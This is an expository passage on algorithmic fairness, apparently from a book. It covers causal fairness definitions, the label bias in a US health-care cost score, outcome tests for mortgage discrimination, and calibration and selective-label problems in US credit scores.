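The choice of causal model can reverse the direction of the counterfactual gap between genders. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two causal models of one setting, one with a direct effect of gender on the outcome and one without it. At a decision threshold of 0.70, the gap is 15 percentage points in the first model and about 4 points in the opposite direction in the second. The paper calls preferring one model to the other a normative judgement.

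Causal definitions can also miss differences that many people would call unfair. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these definitions cover only differences caused by group membership. The definitions exclude differences that arise because something else influenced both a person's group and the decision, although researchers who study health disparities do count such differences.

### Worse on every goal

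*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) criticizes the practical effects of causal definitions. It proves that, for almost every distribution of the relevant variables, any decision policy that satisfies path-specific fairness (including counterfactual fairness) is Pareto dominated. Some other policy would therefore do better on every goal at stake, such as avoiding losses and lending to a disadvantaged group. In college admissions, for example, requiring path-specific fairness can produce a class that is less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could have admitted.

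In the savings bank example, suppose that group affects savings less predictably than before, so that any applicant might have had either of the savings levels found in the other group. The bank adopts the version of counterfactual fairness that compares averages among people with the same data. The kind of applicant with the best chance of a loan must then have a chance equal to the average of the two they might have had in the other group. Neither of those can be higher, so both must be equal to it. The same reasoning then applies to both kinds of applicant in the other group, so the bank must give all 1,800 applicants the same chance.

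If the bank makes 1,000 loans by lottery, it can expect to lend to 611 orange applicants and have 222 defaults. It could instead lend to 350 purple applicants with high savings, all 600 orange applicants with middling savings, and 50 orange applicants with low savings. That would mean more orange borrowers (650) and fewer defaults (173).

The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who values these definitions for their results, but less of one for someone who thinks that treating people worse because of their group is wrong in itself. Such a person could object to the better policy for the savings bank however well it turned out, because it refuses purple applicants with middling savings while lending to orange applicants who have the same savings or less.

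Castro argues in *Just Machines* that counterfactual fairness, like calibration and equal error rates, checks only whether the same rules apply impartially to everyone. In his view, such impartiality is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding wrongful bias.

### Whether race and sex are separate causes

Changing a person's group while holding other things fixed assumes that the group is separate from those things. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny that the two are separate. A causal graph represents sex as a trait that causes other things, such as a person's choice of department. They argue that sex and race are made up of social relations and meanings, so much of what the graph shows as an effect is part of the category itself.

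In the savings bank's town, being excluded from wealth may be part of what it means to be orange. If so, comparing orange and purple applicants who have the same savings leaves out much of what group membership means there, which makes the direct-path test that cleared the bank hard to interpret.

Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the trouble is not the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains, she and Hu propose "constitutive models", which would show how practices, beliefs and relations make up a social category. They do not rule out testing for discrimination, but in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* they say that any test needs a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires in light of it, and that researchers rarely defend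 either.

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes modeling the surroundings that shape people's opportunities, rather than asking what would happen if a person's race or sex changed. These surroundings are not features of any individual.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) replies that researchers can often test for an effect of race by changing a signal of it. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with Black-sounding or white-sounding names, and the CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The names mattered because employers inferred race from them, so the experiment detected an effect of race without changing anyone's race.

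Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see whether authenticity raises the price, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value of authenticity is a social construct, yet authenticity is not the same as the label. Similarly, he argues, race can be a social construct without being identical to the signs by which people recognise it. He adds that the law needs a distinction of this kind, between a change of race and a change in everything about a person. Without it, we could not tell whether an employer rejected someone because of their race or out of plain dislike.

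He accepts that some cases are too complicated for this method. Academics restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump. Many audience members liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This did not rule out a role for sexism in the real debate, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. But if every such gesture has to change with the actor's sex, it is unclear what the experiment tests.

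A credit score is probably closer to the debate than to the CVs, because it may combine many features related to race in different ways. Weinberger treats redlining as more complicated than the problems he tries to solve.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think that Weinberger's reply works only if names, universities and economic position are all signals of race rather than parts of it, which is close to assuming that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are wrong. They propose modelling race at a higher level than the traits that make it up. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, say from crimson to cyan. The red colour can still be said to cause the pecking, because changing any shade of red to any shade of blue has the same effect. Race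 can be a cause in this sense if different changes in the traits that make it up have roughly the same effect on how people are treated.

Changing the name on a CV from Greg to Jamal could affect an employer differently from changing the university from Harvard to Howard, which is historically Black. Mossé and colleagues say that deciding which changes count is partly a moral question. The US Supreme Court faced such a question in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

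Mossé and colleagues point out that finding no difference in a test shows an absence of discrimination only if no other comparison matters morally. A lender whose score passes a causal test would therefore have to defend its choice of comparison as well as its causal graph.

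## A US health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found racial bias in a score that hospitals across the United States were using. They did not need a causal graph, because they could check the score against records of patients' later health and medical costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. To find out why, the researchers compared the score with medical costs, which its makers had trained it to predict. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs.

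Hospitals used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who would benefit most. They can't know in advance who those patients are, so they assume it will be those with the greatest needs, and buy software to predict needs. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. According to industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the US each year.

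The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. It automatically flagged patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who decided whether the programme would help.

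### Two outcomes, two answers

Both checks used a version of sufficiency that works for outcomes measured in dollars or illnesses. Among people with the same score R, the average outcome Y must be the same in both groups:

E[Y | R, A = Black] = E[Y | R, A = white]

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
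| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs differed by 3% to 4%, so an auditor with only the cost records would probably have passed the score. But the number of chronic conditions differed by 26%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

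A check for independence would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic enrolment, so the score seemed to favour them, even though it selected fewer of them than their level of illness warranted.

To estimate how many fewer Black patients the score identified, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the gap more than it forecasts the effect of a better score, because the simulation adds no sick white patients from below the threshold and uses the illnesses patients actually had, which a real score would have to predict.

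### How a score can be right about cost and wrong about need

The software did not use race. It went wrong because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year, and it was still $1,144 after the researchers controlled for the specific illnesses. This gap was not visible in average spending, which was higher for Black patients ($8,442, compared with $7,540 for white patients) because they had more illnesses to treat.

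Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each illness of a white patient and $1,600 on each illness of a Black patient. A perfectly accurate cost score of $8,000 then means four illnesses for a white patient and five for a Black patient. More generally, if spending per illness in group a is k_a, a score calibrated to cost gives

average illnesses at score r = r / k_a

and the group with the lower spending must be sicker at every score. Calibrating the score to illness would reverse the problem. Patients with five illnesses would all get the same score, but the white ones would cost $10,000 and the Black ones $8,000, so an auditor who checked costs would reject the score. Arrests create the same trap for an auditor of COMPAS.

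Obermeyer and colleagues give two explanations for the lower spending on Black patients. Poverty makes care harder to get even for insured people, who may lack transport or be unable to leave work. Race may also affect care directly, through doctors' attitudes or patients' distrust. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Spending on Black patients also went less to specialists and surgery and more to emergency visits and dialysis.

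The score predicted costs correctly, but hospitals used it to judge needs, so patients who had received too little care in the past were less likely to be offered more. Corbett-Davies and Goel would not blame a score for correctly reflecting the effects of past discrimination, but that defence doesn't cover using a cost score to judge needs.

### Retraining on other labels

To see how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and excluded race, but one predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

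| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, but was also of some use for predicting the other two. The models differed far more in the racial make-up of the patients they selected than in accuracy. Since training for accuracy tends to produce sufficiency, each model could come close to satisfying sufficiency for its own label, and a vendor could truthfully report that any of the three had passed.

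Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together they kept the model and its inputs but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers, who took no money from the company, planned to include further improvements in a later version of the product.

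*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar bias in a nationally representative US survey and showed that care-management models trained on the survey reproduce it. The problem was therefore not limited to one hospital or vendor.

### "What it was designed to do"

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, and a hospital that wanted only to predict its spending could have used the score without label bias. A label can be biased only relative to a target, so nobody can certify a score without saying what it will be used for.

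There were reasons to predict cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that care management mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital and does not lower total costs. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had a reason to predict avoidable costs. In the retraining experiment, predicting those instead of total costs raised the Black share of the highest-risk group by half.

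The company's other defence was that the score is only one of many things hospitals should consider, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* also quotes an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The study has some evidence on this, because doctors had the chance to correct the score and made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same number at each score by lottery. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

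In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth in a letter to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful whether or not they were intended.

### What later work has added

Obermeyer and Mullainathan later advised other organisations about their algorithms. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish two causes of bias. Some algorithms predict the right thing, but less accurately for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are less accurate for Black patients. Comparing their readings with true oxygen levels reveals the error. Other algorithms predict the wrong thing, which the *Playbook* calls "label choice bias". Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found this far more common, and warn that no automated check can detect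 it. Someone has to state what the algorithm ought to predict and then test it against that.

The researchers still define bias as a failure of sufficiency, since they think people with the same score should have the same needs whatever their race. Their study therefore supports testing sufficiency against the right outcome, rather than accepting an algorithm because it passes on whichever outcome the vendor chose.

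*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) points out that an explanation of the model would show that cost mattered, but not why equally sick people cost different amounts. Removing race would not have helped either, because the software never used it as an input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. That may be right for those tools, but it does not fix a biased label. In a passage quoted by *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the *Playbook* says that race may be a useful input if the algorithm predicts its ideal target. It adds that an algorithm with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs.

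The inputs can still affect how large the bias is. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two cost-prediction models on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all the available information, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only current health. Regardless of how many places the programme had, the second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. A hospital that has to train a model on cost can reduce the harm by leaving out inputs that predict spending better than they predict illness.

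*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) uses the cost score as its example and tells auditors to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. With a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, the method could identify which outcome would produce the least bias. This makes the comparison easier, but AEquity can select a better outcome only if somebody has already recorded one.

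### When a second outcome exists

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the score against health because hospitals keep medical records as well as bills. The two are not fully independent, since a person who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as smaller bills. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9). But an imperfect measure of health can still reveal bias if we know the direction of its errors. Here, missed diagnoses would hide illness among Black patients, so the true gap was probably larger than the one the researchers measured.

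Measuring everyone in the same way is better. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a US health survey that tested every participant's blood, so researchers could identify people with undiagnosed diabetes. Sometimes asking people is enough. Lecture slides published by the National Academies describe a model that learned from knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported, instead of the severity grade clinicians would give. The model's predictions explained much of a racial gap in pain that the clinicians' grades had left unexplained. Where measuring everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring a smaller sample, which may be large enough to check a model even if it is too small to train one.

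Even a good measure of illness would not settle whether the hospital's score was fair. The programme's places should go to the people it would help most, and the number of chronic conditions is only a proxy for that. Two patients with five conditions each may benefit to very different degrees from a nurse's attention. Measuring that benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without a place, ideally by assigning some places at random.

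Some targets are never recorded. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a doctor who wants to know what a patient's diagnosis would be if everyone had timely and accurate tests. Real-world data do not contain the answer for patients who never had those tests. Courts have no complete record of offences to compare with arrests, and a lender that knows who defaulted has no separate measure of creditworthiness.

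## US credit scores and mortgage defaults

In the early 1990s several economists proposed using mortgage default records to test lenders for discrimination. Researchers, including Alicia Munnell and three colleagues in a 1992 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, had found that lenders refused Black mortgage applicants more often than white ones, and that the applicants' finances did not fully explain the difference. Gary Becker, who introduced the idea of taste-based discrimination, replied in a 1993 *Business Week* article titled "The Evidence Against Banks Doesn't Prove Bias". He and others argued that prejudice would show up in how the loans turned out.

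### The outcome test

Suppose a lender breaks even on applicants with a 10% risk of default. If it has no prejudice, it approves everyone up to that risk. If it dislikes dealing with Black customers, it wants extra profit from them and might refuse any Black applicant whose risk is above 6%. The riskiest Black borrowers it approves then default 6% of the time, and the riskiest white borrowers 10%. An outcome test compares the default rates of Black and white borrowers who only just qualify. If lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard, these Black borrowers should default less often than their white counterparts.

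Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, traces the argument to a 1981 paper by Richard Peterson on how banks treated women. The simplest version compares the average default rates of all Black and all white borrowers. But these averages include many people who were never near the cut-off, which is the problem of infra-marginality again. Galster illustrates this with made-up creditworthiness ratings, where higher is better. Lenders give white applicants a conventional mortgage if they score at least 60. They give those who score at least 20 but below 60 a mortgage insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that mostly serves riskier borrowers. Prejudiced lenders raise these minimums to 65 and 25 for minority applicants.

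| | White applicants | Minority applicants, same bars | Minority applicants, higher bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16, 18 | 10, 16 | 10, 16, 22 |
| FHA mortgage | 32, 50, 59 | 22, 32, 42 | 32, 42, 61 |
| Conventional mortgage | 74, 84, 94 | 61, 71, 81 | 71, 81 |
| Average rating of FHA borrowers | 47 | 32 | 45 |

Prejudice raises the average rating of minority FHA borrowers from 32 to 45, which is still below the white borrowers' average of 47. Minority borrowers would therefore default more often, and comparing averages would suggest that the lenders did not discriminate.

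### What 220,000 FHA loans showed

Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, tried to get round this by comparing borrowers who looked alike on paper. They wrote an applicant's creditworthiness as

C = Xβ + ε

where X is what a researcher can see in the records, such as income and the size of the loan, β is the weight each item deserves, and ε is everything else the lender knows. If lenders set a higher bar for Black applicants, a Black borrower with the same X as a white borrower must on average have had a better ε to get the loan. Black borrowers should then default less at every level of X.

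FHA loans suit this test because prejudice at either the upper or the lower cutoff for the programme raises the average creditworthiness of its Black borrowers. At the upper cutoff, prejudice pushes Black applicants who deserved a conventional mortgage into the programme, and at the lower cutoff it excludes the weakest Black applicants.

Berkovec and colleagues counted defaults up to early 1993 on nearly 220,000 FHA loans made between 1987 and 1989. Among the 1987 borrowers, 9.0% of Black people and 4.3% of white people had defaulted. After controlling for about 100 features of the loan, the borrower and the neighbourhood, they found that Black borrowers were still about 2 percentage points more likely to default. The other two years gave similar results, and lenders also tended to lose more on each Black borrower's default. The theory that lenders were prejudiced predicted the opposite,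 and Berkovec and colleagues concluded that their results did not support a finding of widespread racial bias.

### The argument over hidden differences

The conclusion depends on ε being distributed in the same way among Black and white applicants before the lender makes its choice. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black applicants look identical to a researcher, but the lender can also see their savings, which reveal their true risks:

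| Risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60, approved | 20, approved |
| 8% | 20, approved | 60, approved |
| 12% | 20, approved | 20, refused |
| Default rate of borrowers | 6.4% | 7.0% |

The lender refuses 20 Black applicants who pose the same risk as 20 white applicants it accepts. Its Black borrowers still default more often than its white borrowers, so the researcher comparing default rates would find no sign of prejudice.

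Recording more about each applicant doesn't fix the test. If the researcher could also see savings, he would compare people whose risks were truly equal, and they would default equally often whether or not the lender was prejudiced. Galster calls this a dilemma. The test can detect prejudice only if the lender knows things the researcher doesn't, but the more the researcher can't see, the more likely it is that something other than prejudice explains a difference in default rates.

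The FHA records lacked the borrower's credit history, their most obvious omission. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that leaving it out might have inflated the effect of being Black by as much as 40%, which would not have been enough to reverse the effect. They called this conclusion tentative and accepted that their test could not detect discrimination that left the mix of approved borrowers unchanged. Nor could it detect "statistical" discrimination, in which a lender treats race itself as a sign of risk to make more money.

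Tests based on outcomes can fail to detect statistical discrimination. If Black applicants default more often than white applicants with the same finances, a lender that ignores race will have a higher default rate among its marginal Black borrowers than among its marginal white borrowers. A lender that uses race can pass the test by setting a stricter approval standard for Black applicants until the marginal default rates match, which the law calls disparate treatment.

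In their *Response to Critiques of "Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance"* (1996), Berkovec and colleagues argued that these concerns did not invalidate the use of repayment data, even if the data could not settle every question. In *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination* (1996), Quigley wrote that the higher Black default rates gave "no evidence at all" about discrimination. Bradford and Shlay criticized both sides for not basing their models on how lenders and estate agents actually sold FHA loans.

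Quigley's conclusion seems too strong. If lenders had held Black applicants to a much higher standard and the hidden differences between the groups were small, the effect should have appeared in the FHA records. The results are evidence against both conditions being true together, but they can't distinguish mild prejudice from none.

Berkovec and colleagues later found a way to distinguish prejudice from statistical discrimination. Prejudice costs lenders money, so it should be most common where they face little competition, whereas there is no reason to expect statistical discrimination, which is profitable, to vary with competition. *Discrimination, Competition, and Loan Performance in FHA Mortgage Lending* (1998) relates borrowers' performance to the concentration of the local mortgage market. The results did not reject the hypothesis that lenders were unprejudiced.

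### Whether a score means the same for Black and white borrowers

By the 2000s most lenders relied on credit scores, which companies calculate from credit bureaus' records of people's debts and payments. Testing the scores for sufficiency by race was difficult, because the records do not include race and US law generally bars lenders from asking about it except on mortgage applications. In 2003 Congress ordered a study. For the resulting *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the Federal Reserve matched 301,536 anonymous credit records from June 2003 to the race that people had given when applying for a Social Security card, then checked the records again 18 months later.

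The Federal Reserve ranked everyone who had a credit score on a scale from 1 to 100. On one commercial score, white people averaged 54.0 and Black people 25.6. To test whether the score exaggerated this gap, the Federal Reserve compared each group's repayment record with that of the whole population at the same scores. If Black people had matched the whole population's record at the same scores, 60.3% of them would have had a serious problem on at least one account, such as a payment 90 days late. The actual figure was 65.9%. On newly opened accounts, the predicted figure was 18.3% and the actual figure 21.7%. Controlling for age, sex, marital status, estimated income and neighbourhood reduced the 5.6-point difference on all accounts only to 4.7 points.

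The scores therefore failed sufficiency by race, but the error understated Black borrowers' risk. They also failed it for recent immigrants, who had good reason to complain because the scores overstated their risk. By one measure, their default rate on new accounts was more than 25% lower than predicted. Immigrants, like young people, have short credit files, and they were scored as if they would repay at similar rates.

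The Federal Reserve also built its own scoring model and refitted it using people of only one race. A feature that improves predictions only because it stands in for race, as applicants' home language might for the profiling bank, would not help this model. The scores hardly changed. This is better evidence against disguised use of race than calibration could provide, since the profiling bank's score was perfectly calibrated.

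In 2012, the economists Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner extended the Federal Reserve's analysis, according to *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026). They confirmed that records of missed payments, not the age of people's accounts, produced most of the racial difference in scores.

Bakker and colleagues had much better data. They linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people, so they knew the race that people had reported for themselves and, for those born between 1978 and 1985, their parents' incomes. They took the VantageScore 4.0, a common credit score, that these people had in 2016, and counted how many fell at least 90 days behind on a payment by 2020. Among people who scored 650:

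| Group | Fell 90 days behind |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the poorest fifth | 54% |
| Parents in the richest fifth | 43% |

They estimate that a score which took race into account would widen the gap between Black and white people's average scores from about 100 points to about 130. As with COMPAS and women, using the protected characteristic could make the scores satisfy sufficiency, but here the correction would hurt the disadvantaged group, and the law forbids it.

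The company behind VantageScore had tested the same score in 2022 and reported no such difference. It had no data on individuals' race, so it used the racial make-up of their ZIP codes instead. When Bakker and colleagues repeated the test that way, the difference largely disappeared. An example shows why. Suppose two ZIP codes have equal populations, one 80% Black and 20% white and the other the reverse, and everyone in both scores 650. With the rates above, 58.2% of people in the first and 49.8% in the second fall behind. An analyst who weights each ZIP code by its racial make-up would estimate rates of 56.5% for Black people and 51.5% for white people, a gap of 5 points when the true gap is 14. A lender could therefore pass a test of sufficiency only because the auditor measured race poorly.

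Among 30-year-olds, the most common late payments were overdue phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to a collection agency, followed by medical bills. The label counts these bills, though an unpaid phone bill may be a poor guide to whether someone will repay a loan. When the Federal Reserve left such bills out, the unexplained difference for Black people fell by only about 0.1 points.

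Bakker and colleagues point out that these findings do not clear lenders of discrimination, because much research finds racial gaps in lending where loan officers have discretion. Two mortgage studies found that Black borrowers fell behind more often than white borrowers with similar scores. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, however, found no failure of calibration among mortgage applicants, though they did find a different problem.

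### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied how well a credit score distinguishes between people within each group. They used the credit records of 50 million people, linked to property and marketing data. They tested how well the score ranked mortgage applicants who later defaulted as riskier than those who did not. It performed 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

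Blattner and Nelson considered two explanations for the gap in accuracy. The model might fit minority applicants badly, perhaps because it is not allowed to use race, or their credit files might contain too little information. To test the first, they trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, using both simple methods and advanced machine learning. The gap barely changed. Differences in the files, such as having few loans, a short history or a past default, accounted for about half of it. They argue that better prediction technology cannot solve the problem.

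To see what imprecise scores cost, they built a mathematical model of a mortgage lender, and estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. If risks and errors both follow a bell curve, a sensible lender believes only part of what a score tells it and relies on the group's average for the rest. The share it believes is

λ = σ² / (σ² + s²)

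where σ measures how much true risks vary within the group and s measures the size of the errors. Suppose that s is half of σ for white applicants, and 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Then λ is 0.80 for white applicants and 0.45 for minority applicants. If an applicant's file suggests a risk 10 points below the group's average, the lender will believe 8 points of that for a white applicant but only 4.5 for a minority applicant.

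The lender's estimates are still right on average for both groups, so they pass a calibration test. The safest minority applicants lose out because they can't prove how safe they are. The first lender's green applicants were in the same position when they all got the group's average, but that lender had thrown away the kind of information that this one never had.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it was inefficient to refuse. Their explanation also suggests that the problem sustains itself, because people who get less credit now will have less information in their credit files later.

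Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a better model could help. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) compared a widely used score with a new machine-learning model. The new model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and these groups' standing improved. Both findings could be true, because a new model may improve predictions for minority borrowers without making them as accurate as those for everyone else. But a lender that can choose such a model has less excuse for the errors that remain.

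It is also unclear how much thinner Black people's files are. The Federal Reserve found that Black people were less likely to have a score. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 94% of Black people had a credit file, and they averaged 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white people. The number of accounts is only one measure of how informative a file is, but on these figures it can't explain much of the difference.

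### People who never got a loan

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. If those decisions were discriminatory, the records will misrepresent the group discriminated against, sometimes by making it look less likely to default than it is.

Suppose a bank has branches in two towns, Hill and Valley. In each town, half the applicants with a certain score have a 5% risk of default and the other half have a 25% risk. The loan officers can tell them apart by talking to them. Of the applicants with this score, they approve everyone from Hill but only the safer half from Valley. The bank's records then show a default rate of 15% in Hill and 5% in Valley. An outcome test would rightly conclude that the officers had set a higher bar for Valley. But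 an auditor who uses the same records to test the score will wrongly conclude that it overstates the risk of Valley applicants. If the bank then lowers its risk estimate for Valley applicants with this score to 5% and replaces its officers with software that approves all of them, 15% of the new Valley borrowers will default.

Selective labels can also defeat an attempt to make decisions fairer. Kallus and Zhou's *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that if a prejudiced policy produced the data, a new policy adjusted to be fair on those data will reflect the same prejudices. To see how this can happen, take 100 people in each town who would repay a loan, rated evenly from 1 to 100, with higher ratings for those who look safer. In the past, the bank lent to all 100 in Hill but only to the 50 in Valley rated above 50. It now wants to approve 80% of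 the people who would repay in each town, and it works out the cut-offs from its records:

| | Hill | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 100 | 100 |
| Those in the bank's records | 100 | 50 |
| New rule approves ratings above | 20 | 60 |
| Share approved, according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| Share approved, in fact | 80% | 40% |

The bank would report that it treats the two towns equally, although people in Valley who would repay are half as likely to get a loan. The 50 people it refused in the past are missing from the calculation.

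This problem is less severe for general credit scores than for a single bank, because someone who can't get a mortgage usually has other bills and debts. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether refused mortgage applicants defaulted on something else, such as a car loan. Among people who got mortgages, defaulting on the mortgage was closely correlated with defaulting on other debts.

Their second method is closer to what Becker had in mind. US regulators periodically examine whether banks meet the credit needs of their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly rejected, so their defaults show how risky it is to lend to marginal applicants. The method doesn't cover applicants whom no bank would approve even then.

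### Loans that cause the defaults they predict

Past discrimination can also enter the label through the people who did get loans. A more expensive loan is harder to repay, so a lender that overcharges a group may cause some of that group's defaults. Suppose the towns of Hill and Valley each have 1,000 borrowers who are equally able to repay. Each borrows $1,000 for a year, either from a bank at 9.5% interest or from a finance company at 15.6%, and so owes either $1,095 or $1,156. In both towns, 90% of borrowers can repay either amount, 5% can repay $1,095 but not $1,156, and 5% can repay neither. The banks have few branches in Valley and discourage borrowers from there, so most of them go to the finance company.

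| Lender | Hill borrowers | Hill defaults | Valley borrowers | Valley defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 9.5% | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| Finance company, 15.6% | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 90 |

A scoring company that studies these records will find that 5% of the bank's customers and 10% of the finance company's customers default, and it will score people accordingly. The score is calibrated within groups because the default rate it predicts for each lender's customers is accurate in both towns. People in Valley get worse scores on average and default more often.

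A new lender that uses the score will have good reason to keep charging the two rates. If defaulters repay nothing, it gets back about $1,040 on the average loan in both towns, since 95% of $1,095 is almost the same as 90% of $1,156. It makes no extra profit in Valley, so even an outcome test based on profits would show nothing wrong. Next year's defaults will again match the score's predictions. Yet the borrowers in the two towns are identical, and if everyone had paid 9.5%, there would have been 50 defaults in each.

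Some of this resembles the American market. The Federal Reserve found that, among people with similar scores, Black and Hispanic borrowers took a larger share of their instalment loans from finance companies than white borrowers did. Black borrowers also paid higher interest on every kind of loan whose rate it could estimate, although some of the differences were small.

It is harder to establish whether the higher prices caused more defaults. Black borrowers defaulted more than their scores predicted, and the Federal Reserve found that the type of lender, the size of the loan and the interest rate explained "virtually none" of the difference. But this was a regression on loans as lenders had priced them, not an experiment. It also concerned only differences between people with the same score. If expensive loans had caused defaults in earlier years, those defaults would already have lowered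 the borrowers' scores, and comparing people with equal scores would hide the effect.

Bakker and colleagues have evidence on that earlier stage. The racial gap in scores is already 95 points by age 25, before most people have borrowed much, and missed payments account for most of it. The most common missed payments are on phone and utility bills, which cost everyone about the same, so they doubt that discriminatory loan terms explain most of the gap. Loan prices could still have some effect, since someone with an expensive car loan might let the phone bill go unpaid, but this evidence makes a large effect less likely.

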